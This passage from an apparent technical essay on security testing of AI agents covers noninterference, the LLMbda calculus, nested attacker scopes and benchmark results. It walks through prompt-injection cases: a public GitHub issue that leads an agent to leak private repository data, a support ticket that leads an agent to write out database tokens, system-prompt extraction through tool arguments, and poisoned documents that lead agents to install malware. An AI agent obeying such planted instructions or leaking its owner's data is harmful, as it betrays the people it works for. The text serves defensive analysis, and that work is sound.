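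To test confidentiality, the tester keeps the stranger's message fixed and changes the account number in the memory notes, say from one ending in 4417 to one ending in 9052. O is the mail that reaches the stranger. If the message contains the planted instruction, the stranger receives a different number in each run, so the assistant has leaked it. If the message is the ordinary invoice, the stranger receives nothing in either run, and the comparison shows no leak. A test that uses only harmless messages can miss the leak, so the confidentiality requirement has to hold for every a.

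The tester must not change a and s together. If the assistant sends an automatic reply that quotes the message it answers, changing the stranger's message would change what the stranger sees but reveal only what the stranger wrote.

Unlike the confidentiality test of Alpay and Alpay, which searches the output for a secret string, this comparison detects a number that the model has spelled out in words, reversed or cut to its last digit. Their attacker also, oddly, knows the secret in advance. The comparison rules this out because both runs use the same attack text, which therefore cannot contain a number that differs between them.

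The drawback of noninterference is that no single run can show a violation. Whether a mail containing the digit 1 is a leak depends on what the assistant would have sent if the secret had been different. More generally, *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* contrasts safety properties, which typically rule out some undesirable behaviour, with security properties, which cannot be captured that way. An attack success rate counts bad events in individual runs, so it measures something narrower than noninterference.

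### Leaks through the choice of branch

Two-run comparisons also detect Denning's implicit flows. Suppose the mail assistant runs code that sends the stranger "1" if the owner's bank balance is above 10,000 euros and "0" otherwise. Both messages are constants, so a monitor that tracks only copied values misses the leak. But the stranger receives different messages in two runs with balances of 5,000 and 15,000 euros. If the stranger can repeat this with a new threshold each time, 20 runs are enough to find any whole-euro balance up to about a million, because each answer halves the remaining range.

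Denning's rule for such flows covers every branch a program might take. CaMeL, an agent system in which one model writes a program and another, without tools, reads the untrusted data, applies secret labels only in the branches its programs do take. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found a leak through a branch the program does not take. Their example works like this program:

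```
rich = True
tmp = True
if balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email(stranger, "rich")
```

If the balance is high, tmp becomes False and receives a secret label. The program then skips the fourth line, so rich stays True and keeps its public label, and the mail goes out. If the balance is low, tmp stays True and public, rich becomes False, and no mail goes out. The monitor accepts both runs, but the stranger learns about the balance from whether a mail arrives. Garby and colleagues trace this trick to work by Fenton in 1974.

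Some systems accept such leaks deliberately. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, an agent system whose confidentiality guarantee is explicit secrecy, a weaker property than noninterference. Explicit secrecy covers secrets that the system copies or computes with, but not secrets that only affect which branch it takes. Costa and colleagues argue that this guarantee, together with checks on individual actions, is enough to stop most practical prompt injections. Garby and colleagues object that an attacker can make leaks through branches efficient, and the 20-run search above supports their objection when the attacker can trigger many runs. Explicit secrecy makes more sense against an attacker who gets one attempt, since a single yes-or-no answer reveals little of an account number.

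### When the model's outputs are random

We have assumed so far that the same inputs always give the same outputs. Costa and colleagues also treat the language model as a fixed function from a conversation to a response. But most deployed agents sample the model's words from a probability distribution, so two runs can differ even when nothing in the system has changed.

Equality of outputs then becomes equality of distributions. Integrity requires that the probability of each possible T be the same whichever message the stranger sends, and confidentiality requires that the probability of each possible O be the same whichever account number is in the notes. A common measure of a violation is the statistical distance between two distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in the probability of each outcome. It equals the largest difference in the probability of any event,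 so the difference for any one event is a lower bound on it.

Here is an invented example. A tester runs the mail assistant 100 times with a neutral email and 100 times with an attacking one, and counts the runs in which it forwards a message to the stranger. This happens once with the neutral email and 31 times with the attacking one. The estimated difference is 0.31 − 0.01 = 0.30. Its standard error is

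√(0.01 × 0.99/100 + 0.31 × 0.69/100) ≈ 0.047,

which gives a 95% interval of about 0.21 to 0.39. The interval is far from zero, so the result is strong evidence that the email influences forwarding. The neutral runs matter because the assistant sometimes forwards mail without any attack. If it had done so in 30 of the 100 neutral runs, an attack success rate of 31% would show almost no influence.

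The interval assumes that the tester chose the attacking email beforehand. A tester who tries 50 emails and reports the one with the largest difference will tend to overstate its effect, since that difference was probably due partly to chance. Estimating the effect from a new set of runs with the same email removes this bias.

Finding no events in 100 runs is still compatible with a true rate of about 3%, because at that rate the chance of seeing none is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. Lowering this limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs with no events, and even then the result applies only to the one email and one request tested.

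A guarantee is much easier to refute than to prove. If the agent is deterministic, one pair of runs with different outputs refutes it. If the agent is randomized, a single run can refute a claim that something never happens, but refuting a claim that two distributions are equal takes many runs. Sampling cannot prove either kind of claim, because the stranger can write more messages than anyone can test and some outcomes may be too rare to appear. A guarantee for all messages requires a proof about the software around the model.

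### The LLMbda calculus

Garby and colleagues provide such a proof for LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. It extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language built from functions, with operations on conversations:

- **send** adds a message to the current conversation.
- **recv** samples the model's response, adds it to the conversation, and runs the response as code.
- **@** combines the two, sending a prompt and receiving the response.
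- **fork** runs part of a program in a copy of the conversation, then restores the original.
- **clear** empties the conversation.

Every value has a label, which in the basic examples can contain U for untrusted, S for secret, both or neither. Programs can add labels to data, test them, and stop if a label is not acceptable. The conversation also has a label, which combines the labels of everything sent to it. Code that the model writes runs under the conversation's label, so everything the code computes is at least as secret and as untrusted as what the model read.

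LLMbda also keeps a label for the current branch. In one example, a program tells the model that x is false. If a secret is true, it then tells the model that x is true, and it then asks for x in either case. The interpreter stops the program when the program tries to send the message from the secret branch to the public conversation. Relabelling the conversation as secret at that point would not be enough, because the program would skip the message whenever the secret was false. The conversation would then stay public, so its label would reveal the secret.

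The paper illustrates this for email with two agents. Alice asks for a reminder about a meeting, and a mail from Bob contains a planted instruction to send a cancellation. An agent that reads Bob's mail in its main conversation sends the cancellation. Even without the planted instruction, the agent's correct reminder has the label U, because the same conversation holds both the mail and the tool calls. A rule that outgoing text must be trusted would block both the cancellation and the reminder.

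The other agent writes its program before reading any mail. The program gives Bob's mail to the model in a forked and cleared conversation and takes back only the sender's address. The subject and body are already in the program, and the tool that sends mail checks that both are trusted. This agent sends the correct reminder even when the planted text is present. The theorem shows that no possible text in Bob's mail can influence a subject or body that passes the check. It does not protect the recipient, because the address comes from the untrusted mail.

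That gap could also expose one of Alice's secrets. The example's check accepts text labelled secret as long as it is trusted. If the program put an account number in the body, and planted text steered the message to the attacker's address, the attacker would receive the number. This would not contradict the theorem, because the message is labelled secret and the theorem concerns observers who see only public values. The labels on outgoing mail must therefore match what the attacker can actually read. Garby and colleagues describe a stricter variant that sends secret text only to approved recipients.

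### What the theorem covers

The central theorem in the July 2026 version of the paper is *termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference*. It applies to any program in the language and any observer, defined by the labels that observer may see. If two starting states differ only in data the observer may not see, the two distributions of results, as the observer sees them, must be compatible.

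The definition of "compatible" allows for runs that produce no result, because they never finish or because a check stops them. Each possible result has two probabilities, one under each distribution, and the distributions are compatible if the larger probabilities for each result add up to at most 1. For example, a program might answer "yes" with probability 0.5 and "no" with probability 0.3 for one secret, 0.6 and 0.2 for another, and stop without an answer otherwise. The larger values add up to 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, so the theorem allows this difference. It would not allow a program that always finishes and answers "yes" with probability 0.9 for one secret and 0.1 for the other, because the larger values add up to 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8.

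If every run finishes, compatible distributions must be equal. If the model is deterministic, the condition reduces to the standard one, in which two runs that both finish must give the same visible results. Garby and colleagues first tried a definition that compares only the runs that finish, but rejected it as incorrect.

The theorem therefore permits a secret to affect whether a run finishes. The paper shows that the statistical distance between the distributions of finished results under two secrets is at most the average of their probabilities of not finishing. If the mail assistant fails to finish in 4% of runs whichever secret it holds, that distance is at most 0.04. An attacker who can also tell that a run has stopped without finishing may distinguish the secrets slightly better when the two failure rates differ, but the total distance is at most the larger rate.

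That limit applies to one run, and repetition can defeat it. CaMeL's monitor runs inside a retry loop that it does not track. Garby and colleagues point out that an attacker could learn from each attempt whether the policy blocked a program, and so recover a whole secret bit by bit. LLMbda programs contain their own retry loops, so the labels cover those loops, but not a scheduler outside the language that restarts a stopped agent every morning.

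Real tools create a further gap, because the theorem compares only final results. An agent that sends mail while it runs could send the stranger messages numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, then stop when the number matches a secret. The last message to arrive would reveal the whole secret rather than one bit. LLMbda avoids this by treating tools as functions inside the program, so a stopped run leaves no result behind. Garby and colleagues acknowledge that they model data sources the same way, and that a better model would include external tools and data sources.

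### What LLMbda requires people to trust

The proof holds even if an attacker fully controls the model's responses, because the resulting code can only use the tools it has been given, and their checks still apply. The guarantee depends on tool developers labeling each source correctly and placing a check wherever a consequential action occurs. It also assumes that a response depends only on the conversation sent to the model. If a provider's service carried memories from one conversation to the next, clearing a conversation would no longer isolate it.

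Garby and colleagues wrote the proofs and the interpreter in Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. The theorems therefore apply to the program that runs the agent, though not to the network code that contacts the model. LLMbda also allows endorsement, and a version of the theorem shows that secrets remain protected when a program uses it.

To see whether an agent can still do useful work under these rules, they built one called Randori and tested it on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. They paired each of 16 tasks with each of 9 attacks and ran all 144 pairs three times with each of three models. The attacks succeeded in 2 of the 1,296 runs. In both, the task was to pay a bill as described in a file, the attacker had replaced the file, and the agent's program had endorsed its contents. With GPT-5.2 and no attack, Randori completed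 36 of 48 task runs, while CaMeL with its policy checks on completed 18.

Much of Randori's resistance to attack came from writing the program before reading untrusted data, rather than from the labels. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needed a tool or file that would never appear in a program written for the owner's task, so this order was generally enough to stop it. The remaining 47 pairs test the labels more directly. With two of the models, Randori resisted attack in all 141 runs of those pairs, giving a 95% interval of 92.4% to 100% for its resistance rate. Garby and colleagues based the interval on 47 pairs because three repetitions of the same pair are not independent evidence. Treating all 141 runs as independent would have raised the lower end to 97.3%.

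### From the definition to a test plan

A scope (R, W) tells a tester what access to give the attacker. Noninterference adds what to change, what to compare, and which attacker choices the result is supposed to cover. For the stranger and the mail assistant, a plan could look like this:

| | Integrity test | Confidentiality test |
|---|---|---|
| Change between runs | The stranger's message | The account number in the memory notes |
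| Keep the same | The owner's request and all other contents | The stranger's message, the owner's request and all other contents |
| Compare | Calls that send mail, delete something or change the notes, with their arguments | Mail that reaches the stranger |
| Full claim covers | Every pair of messages the stranger could send | Every message the stranger could send, with every pair of account numbers |

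When a model's outputs are random, testers need to compare two sets of runs. They also need to choose which outputs to compare before they see the results. For example, if they compare only the recipients of outgoing emails, they will miss an attack that changes the text of an email to the right person.

Formal claims and experiments usually differ in the last row. A test can cover only a sample of the stranger's messages, so the plan should specify how the tester picks them, whether from a fixed list or by a search with a stated number of attempts. In a deterministic system, the full claim includes attackers who adapt to earlier replies, because any sequence of messages they send is one of the possible histories, but a fixed list of messages does not include them.

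The scope also has to state the range of requests the owner may make. An assistant that passes when asked to summarise the mail may fail when asked to answer it, because answering requires it to send something. The result can also depend on the other secrets. If the assistant reveals the account number only when the calendar shows that the owner is travelling, a tester who changes the number while the calendar shows the owner at home will find no leak. The tester therefore has to repeat the comparison with different calendars.

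In the threat model of Costa and colleagues, the attacker can alter data that tools fetch from untrusted sources and can see the effects of certain tool calls, but does not directly see the model's inputs or outputs. A tester could fill in both columns of the table from this description after listing which tool calls have visible effects. Public web searches could be on that list, since Costa and colleagues note that a search may show up in a website's visitor statistics. The tester would then have to compare search terms as well as outgoing mail.

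## Why nested scopes misorder attackers

A tester can order a few attackers from weakest to strongest, with each scope containing the one before it, instead of choosing among thousands of possible scopes. This series is easy to explain, and it lets readers see how strong an attacker an agent withstood and compare two agents level by level. The order is provably correct for attackers who make the best possible use of their access.

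To see why, fix the agent, the owner's request, the attacker's goal and the number of attempts. Let V(R, W) be the highest probability of success that any attacker with scope (R, W) can achieve. If R ⊆ R′ and W ⊆ W′, an attacker with the larger scope can copy any strategy available with the smaller one. They ignore whatever only R′ lets them read, and leave the components that only W′ lets them alter as they would otherwise have been. (A supplier who has to write the tool descriptions can write honest ones.) The agent then receives the same inputs, so the chance of success is the same. Therefore

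V(R, W) ≤ V(R′, W′).

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) applies this reasoning to attacks on machine learning models. A white-box attacker, who knows a model's internals, can do everything a black-box attacker can do without knowing them, and so should do better. The proof guarantees only that the white-box attacker does no worse.

The goal has to stay the same at every level. If the goal is to learn the mail assistant's account number, an attacker who can directly read the memory notes succeeds without attacking anything. If the tester then switches to a harder goal, they can no longer use the proof to compare the levels.

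A ranking of danger needs more than this inequality. It relies on four premises:

1. Realistic attackers fit into one line, each scope containing the one before.
2. Measured attack success rises along the line.
3. An agent that passes a test at a high level is safe at the lower ones.
4. Attackers at low levels can do little harm.

### Most scopes do not fit into one line

In a nested series, each scope must add at least one permission to the one before it. The mail assistant has 12 permissions, so the longest series includes 13 of the 4,096 possible scopes, from no permissions to all 12.

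Far more scopes can be mutually incomparable. There are 924 ways to choose exactly six of the 12 permissions, and none of these scopes contains another because they are all different sets of the same size. No larger collection is possible, by a theorem Emanuel Sperner published in 1928. This can be proved by considering the 12! orders in which the permissions can be granted one at a time. A scope with k permissions appears as the first k granted in k!(12 − k)! of these orders, which is at least 6! × 6!. Two incomparable scopes never appear in the same order, since the scopes along one order are nested. There can therefore be at most 12!/(6! × 6!) = 924 mutually incomparable scopes.

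Any nested series contains at most one of those 924 scopes, so including every scope would require at least 924 series. If a tester picks two different scopes at random, the chance that one contains the other is about 6%.

These counts include many scopes that no real attacker has, so they don't show whether realistic attackers' scopes form a nested sequence. The scopes of the mail assistant's three attackers don't. The supplier's and the malicious user's scopes both contain the stranger's, but neither contains the other, because only the supplier can rewrite tool descriptions and only the malicious user can type requests. A nested sequence can therefore include the stranger's scope and either of the other two, but not all three.

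*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* nevertheless places attackers like these on a single axis. This axis, one of four in the survey's "capability gradient", describes the attacker's position. It runs from external (someone who can only plant content where the agent may find it) through semi-trusted (a malicious user) to supply chain (someone who can compromise models, tools or frameworks). These positions are not nested, because an attacker who moves from malicious user to supplier loses the ability to type requests. The axes for knowledge, from black-box to white-box, and persistence, from a single interaction to a long campaign, are plausibly nested. A caption exempts the fourth axis, the attacker's goal, from the ordering. Elsewhere the survey acknowledges that the actors "are not totally ordered", since a malicious operator and a malicious supplier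 threaten different parts of the system and require different controls.

A tester can restore the nesting by giving the top attacker the permissions of both the supplier and the user. If no attack works for this combined attacker, none works for the supplier or the user alone, so the combined attacker is useful for proving an agent safe. A successful attack is harder to interpret because it may need a combination of permissions that no real attacker has.

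Other threat models keep their attackers separate. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026) describes an external content attacker and a supply chain attacker as two profiles. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) has one scenario each for an attacker who controls the user's task, external content, the agent's stored memory, or a skill (an add-on for the agent). Each of these four attackers can write to something the others can't, so no two are comparable.

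Reading rights don't have to grow with writing rights either. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports a competition in which participants could write into only one fixed part of one source, such as an email or a web page, but saw the whole conversation that came before the attack. A tool supplier may be able to write more without ever seeing the conversation.

### DoomArena's separate and combined attackers

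The other premises depend on what happens when people run attacks. Boisvert, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *DoomArena*, presented software that adds attacks to existing agent benchmarks and lets testers switch between attackers. A tester specifies three things:

- the attackable component, such as the user or a product catalogue;
- the attack choice, which is the method that produces the malicious content;
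- the success filter, which checks whether the attacker reached the goal.

An "attack gateway" then inserts the malicious content at the chosen point while the agent works. The attackable components correspond to W, but the configuration has no separate setting for R, so what the attacker sees depends on which attack is chosen. The simplest attack inserts the same text at every step. A more advanced attack uses a language model, which can receive the history of the run, details of the agent's tools, and examples of attacks that worked or failed. Two tests with the same attackable component can therefore give the attacker very different reading rights.

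Boisvert and colleagues first used DoomArena on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks. They tested a malicious user, a malicious catalogue, and both together. These are the attack success rates without any defence:

| Model | Malicious user | Malicious catalogue | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.3% | 34.8% | 70.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 11.0% | 17.4% | 69.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.7% | 39.1% | 39.5% |

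The combined attacker has the highest rate in every row, as expected under a nested ranking. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the increase from 39.1% to 39.5% is too small to distinguish from noise, given standard deviations of 1.1 and 2.2 points.

But the columns measure different things. In the malicious-user test, the user tried to get compensation or upgrades they weren't entitled to from an airline agent, over 50 tasks. In the malicious-catalogue test, the attacker used the catalogue to try to obtain personal details, such as the customer's name and ZIP code, from a retail agent of a different design, over 115 tasks. The domain, the type of agent and the goal all changed along with the scope, and any of them could account for the gap between 2.7% and 39.1%. One caption in the paper places both figures in the airline setting, but the results table lists the catalogue test under retail.

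Another problem is that the combined rate counts only trials in which both attacks ran. Suppose an agent opens the catalogue in 50 of 100 tasks and the attack succeeds in 30 of those. The success rate is 30% over all tasks but 60% over the tasks where the agent opened the catalogue. Leaving out the other tasks doubles the rate, even though the agent is no more vulnerable. GPT-4o's 70.8% may therefore overstate the effect of adding a second attacker.

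The models DoomArena tested are also old. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* gives Anthropic's figures for a much later model, Claude Opus 5. Attacks on browser agents succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios, and the success rate after 15 attempts on a more general test was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic says prompt injection is the area of agent safety where Opus 5 improved most over its predecessor. DoomArena's percentages are weak evidence of how often attacks succeed today, but they can still help check whether a ranking of scopes predicts a ranking of results.

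### Larger scopes with lower scores

A second set of tests by Boisvert and colleagues makes a fairer comparison, because the tasks and the agent stay the same. The attacker buys advertising space on a website and hides instructions in a banner, a pop-up or both. The instructions tell the agent to open an address that the attacker controls. On 192 shopping tasks, the results included:

| Model and defence | Banner | Pop-up | Both |
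|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no defence | 40.6% | 42.7% | 97.4% |
| GPT-4o, no defence | 35.4% | 92.7% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o with Llama Guard | 22.4% | 92.1% | 69.3% |

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the combined attack was much stronger than the banner or the pop-up alone. Even if the two had succeeded on different tasks, their separate successes would have covered only 83.3% of tasks. Unless variation between runs explains the difference, the combined attack must have succeeded on some tasks where neither part worked alone. A tester who had only the two separate results would have badly underestimated an attacker who buys both spaces.

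For GPT-4o with Llama Guard, a small model that screens for unsafe content, adding the banner to the pop-up instead lowered the success rate by 22.8 points. The standard errors were 1.9 and 3.3 points, so the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. Llama Guard stops the task when it flags something, and the attack then fails. Turning it on reduced success by 13.0 points for the banner but only 0.6 for the pop-up. One plausible explanation is that the banner's text triggered the guard in runs where the pop-up would otherwise have succeeded.

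This doesn't contradict the proof, because an attacker with both spaces could put an honest advertisement in the banner and succeed 92.1% of the time. The 69.3% is the success rate of one attack, so it is only a lower bound on what the larger scope allows.

Detection is a general reason for such reversals. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review of defences for classifiers, points out that a larger change to an input is more likely to fool the classifier but also more likely to trigger a detector. A good defence can therefore keep the success rate from rising steadily as attacks get stronger.

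Attacks that use more access may also have more steps that can fail. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) compared single and compound attacks on agents that use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside software. Over 2,579 runs with four models, the compound attacks succeeded 27.3% of the time and the single attacks 36.5%. The paper suggests that multi-step attacks fail more often because they require more tool use and must carry the malicious content further. If an attack has three independent steps that each work 70% of the time, the whole attack works only about 34% of the time.

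A third reason is that a larger scope takes longer to search. Suppose a tester has 20 attempts, and each malicious email has an independent 10% chance of working. If the scope includes only the inbox, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Suppose the scope also includes four useless components, and the tester, who doesn't know where to look, divides the attempts equally among all five. Only four attempts go to the inbox, and the chance of success falls to 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. The larger scope would be no worse for an attacker who knew to target the inbox.

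*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025) states that attacks through several parts of a tool at once pose a greater risk in real deployments. The best possible attacker poses at least as much risk with access to several parts as with access to one, but a particular mixed attack may still be less effective than a simple one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends examining the cases where only the weaker attacker succeeds, since a reversal often means that the stronger attack needs improvement. Testers can also rerun every attack they found for a smaller scope at the larger one and report the best result. The larger scope's score should then be lower than the smaller scope's only by chance.

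That remedy is unavailable for incomparable scopes, where either attacker can have the higher success rate. In the competition described by *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), participants made about 1.8 million attempts to make 22 models violate their policies. Attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded 5.7% of the time, while attacks planted in outside data succeeded 27.1% of the time. The capability gradient puts the malicious user above the outsider, the reverse of this order. The gap also appears within categories of goals, with rates of 7.8% against 29.8% for breaches of confidentiality and 4.2% against 36.8% for prohibited actions. The comparison isn't controlled, because participants chose what to attack and how much effort to spend.

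*MCPSecBench* (2025) reports results that fit a ranking by position better. Attacks from the server that supplies the tools, or from the host program that runs the agent, succeeded more often than attacks through the client, which mainly used prompt injection. Every server-side attack succeeded more than 75% of the time. The paper attributes the difference to models being increasingly trained to refuse prompt injections, while misuse hidden in a tool avoids the language that usually triggers a refusal. If so, an attacker with less access might also succeed by finding another way to avoid what the models have learned to resist.

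### Passing one test and failing another

If no possible attack works at a larger scope, none works at any scope inside it. In practice, passing a test means only that the attacks tried didn't work, or didn't work often. Even a perfect result at one scope doesn't show whether attacks work at another when neither scope contains the other.

On τ-bench, the malicious user succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2.7% of the time, and the malicious catalogue succeeded 39.1% of the time. A tester who considered the malicious user the stronger attacker might see its low success rate and skip the catalogue test. Which model is safer also depends on the attacker. GPT-4o was about ten times as vulnerable as Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the malicious user, but slightly less vulnerable to the malicious catalogue.

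*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested three kinds of attack with the same goal, making agents install malware, on 18 models available in mid-2025. In the direct attack, the malicious command was in the user's prompt. In the second, it was hidden in a document that the agent retrieved for an innocent user. In the third, one agent read such a document and passed the command to another agent, which could run it. The study tested each model with six versions of the prompt, running each version up to three times, and counted the model as vulnerable if the malware ran even once.

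The direct attack worked on 17 of the 18 models, the poisoned document on 15, and the attack through another agent on all 18. A version of Llama 4 resisted both the direct attack and the poisoned document but ran the malware when the request came from another agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 resisted only the poisoned document.

In the attack through another agent, the attacker had the same direct access as in the second attack, the ability to poison a document, even though the attack can look like a higher level of access. The difference was that the system had a second agent, which extended the attacker's effective scope. A result for one attacker scope therefore applies only to the design tested, and adding an agent can invalidate it without giving the attacker any new permission.

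Changing the environment can do the same. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 prompt injection attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on and no added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without added safeguards and 57.1% with them.

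### A public issue and private repositories

Even a correct ranking of scopes doesn't show how much harm each attacker can do. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (26 May 2025) demonstrated how someone with very little access could obtain private data. GitHub hosts software projects in public or private repositories, and anyone with an account can usually post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public one. The attack used GitHub's MCP server, which lets an agent work with the repositories in its owner's account.

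The researchers set up an account with a public repository for a Pac-Man game and several private ones. The attack had four steps:

1. The attacker posted an issue on the public repository. It said that the author deserved more recognition, and asked for information about the author from all their repositories.
2. The owner asked Claude 4 Opus, running in the Claude Desktop app, to look at the open issues.
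3. The agent read the planted issue and followed it, bringing data from the private repositories into its context.
4. The agent put the information into a pull request, a proposed change to the project's files, on the public repository.

The pull request, which anyone could read, including the attacker, revealed the names of private repositories and the owner's salary and plan to move to South America. Claude Desktop asks the owner to approve each tool call by default, so the attack could work only if the owner approved the calls or had turned off the approval requests. Invariant Labs noted that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching what the agent does.

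For this attacker, W contained the public issues and R contained the public repository, including its pull requests. That is about as little access as an attacker can have while still reaching the agent. The tools were trustworthy and worked as intended, so the attacker didn't need a position in the supply chain. Each step used a legitimately granted permission, and the harm came from combining the steps, as when the mail assistant leaks the account number.

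By comparison, DoomArena's malicious airline customer would be higher on the capability gradient but wanted only compensation or an upgrade. The proof about nested scopes still holds, because someone who also had the owner's password could steal the same data and more. But the proof sets no upper limit on the harm from the smaller scope. That limit depends mostly on what data the agent can read and where it can send that data.

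Willison's commentary on the attack, *GitHub MCP Exploited*, describes a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send data out. The owner's choices about the agent determine the first and third, so the attacker only has to supply the instructions.

Success rates don't capture this kind of difference. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) criticises benchmarks that record only whether an attack succeeded, because a yes-or-no result doesn't distinguish between a blocked attempt, an irreversible deletion and a data leak to an outsider. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) proposes recording separately whether an attack changed the model's response, changed the agent's plan or action, or caused a verifiable change to the system. In the GitHub attack, the agent's decision to open the private repositories would have counted as a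 change to its plan, even if the owner had then refused permission.

Invariant Labs recommended limiting an agent to one repository per session. That would have stopped this agent from moving from the public repository to the private ones, but it would also prevent legitimate tasks that involve several repositories. Invariant Labs argued that GitHub could not solve the problem by changing its server alone, because the weakness was in the design of the whole agent system.

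GitHub (2025) began filtering out invisible characters and hidden markup by default, but this wouldn't have removed the request in the Pac-Man issue, which was in visible text. In December 2025, it also added an optional "lockdown mode" to the server. In public repositories, this mode stops the agent from reading issues, pull requests and comments written by people who don't have permission to change the code, so it would have kept the Pac-Man issue from the agent. It also blocks genuine bug reports written by strangers, so an owner who wants the agent's help with those has to leave it off and accept an attacker with a larger scope.

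## Read-only access, partial writing and side observations

Testers often describe an attacker by listing compromised components. But "a compromised inbox" could mean that a stranger reads every message, deletes some of them, or adds one message and never sees the inbox at all. The pair (R, W) already separates reading from altering, but it treats each as all or nothing and leaves out what an attacker can infer without reading the contents. Four kinds of access need separate descriptions:

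- reading without writing, where a component is in R but not in W, like a published system prompt that only the developer can change;
- writing without reading, where a component is in W but not in R, like the inbox for a stranger who can only send mail to it;
- partial writing, where the attacker may make only certain changes, such as filling in one field, adding text at the end or entering at most 200 characters;
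- side observation, where the attacker sees an effect of the contents, such as a delay or an error message, but not the contents themselves.

The pair can express the first two. The other two need extra notation.

### Reading a prompt to prepare an attack

An attacker who can read a system prompt but not change it can still use it to write a better attack elsewhere. *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective* (Xie, Luo et al., 2025) tests this on six coding agents: Cursor, Claude Code, Copilot, Windsurf, Cline and Trae. In the first phase, the attacker runs their own copy of the agent and connects it to a tool that requests the agent's system prompt as an argument. Models that refuse to print their system prompt in a chat often supply it this way.

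In the second phase, a victim connects the agent to another tool that the attacker controls, then asks for something harmless, such as a maze game. The attacker writes the tool's description and the results it returns, and tries to make the agent run a command of the attacker's choice. The attacker can't change the model or the system prompt, and can't call the agent's built-in command tool directly.

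The attacker never touches the victim's copy of the system prompt and doesn't need to, because every copy of a release has the same prompt. The prompt isn't in R in the first phase, when the agent copies it and the attacker reads only what arrives at their own tool, but it belongs in R in the second phase, because the attacker already has the text. The effective scope of one attack can therefore become the direct scope of the next. A tester should normally assume that the attacker has read the system prompt of any agent the public can install.

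From the leaked text, the attacker learned the command tool's name and the agent's prompt format, which could then be imitated. The text also showed which agents would be easier targets. Trae and Cline had explicit rules against running certain commands, but Cursor had no comparable rule. With GPT-5 as the model, the second phase succeeded in 20% of attempts on both Trae and Cline, and in 90% on Cursor.

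Xie and colleagues measured the leak in two ways. They first simulated the agents, using prompts that a security researcher had collected in a public repository. The text recovered by their new method had an average similarity to those prompts of 0.891 to 0.958, depending on the agent, while no older method exceeded 0.691. They had no original prompts for the real products, so they scored each method by its share of the sentences that any method recovered. The new method had the highest share for 18 of 25 combinations of agent and model. This measure can overstate a method's success when the other methods fail. A method that recovers ten sentences when the others recover none scores 100%, however long the prompt is.

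In the second phase, the attack succeeded at least 20% of the time on all 25 combinations. In later releases, the success rate fell to zero on Claude Code and to at most 30% on Cursor, but it was still 100% on Cline, Windsurf and Trae with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Xie and colleagues mainly credit a design change in Cursor and Claude Code, which now show the model only the names of tools at first instead of their full descriptions. Their results support this, since the rate fell even with the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 100% to 20% on Cursor and from 70% to zero on Claude Code. But the model matters too, since every attempt failed against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, even on Cline and Windsurf, which lack this design. Each figure comes from about ten attempts, so a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%.

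None of these tests shows how much the leaked prompt contributed. Attacks adapted from three existing benchmarks almost always failed, but they differed from the new attack in more than the leaked details. Another comparison put the whole attack into the tool description, which tests the value of the second channel and not of the leak. The missing experiment would repeat the same attack without the agent-specific details. It would estimate

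V(R ∪ {system prompt}, W) − V(R, W),

the increase in the best attacker's chance of success from reading the prompt. The proof about nested scopes guarantees only that this difference isn't negative.

### One ticket in a shared database

Partial access is common when many people share one table or file. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, discusses a scenario devised by General Analysis. Supabase provides databases for applications, and its MCP server lets an agent query them. In the scenario, a company keeps its support tickets and its private access tokens in the same database. Pomerium's *When AI Has Root*, from a vendor of access control software, describes who can use what:

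- a customer can open tickets and add messages to them, but has no access to other customers' tickets;
- a human support worker can read and answer tickets but can't open the sensitive tables;
- the developer's agent, Cursor, connects with a key that gives it access to every table.

The limits on the customer come from row-level security, a set of database rules that decide which rows of a table each account may use. The attack gets around them in four steps:

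1. The customer files a ticket with a message addressed to the agent. It tells the agent to read the table of tokens and add the contents to the ticket.
2. The developer asks Cursor to list the latest tickets.
3. The agent reads the message, follows it, and writes the tokens into the ticket as a new message.
4. The customer reloads the ticket and reads them.

A tester can split the table of support messages into the customer's own ticket, which the customer can read and add to, and all other tickets, which the customer cannot access. Marking the whole table as compromised would give the customer access to everyone's tickets. The test would then count a theft even if the agent wrote the tokens into the wrong ticket, where the real customer would never see them. But the attack would be ruled out if the whole table were marked as not compromised, because both the instructions and the stolen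 data pass through it.

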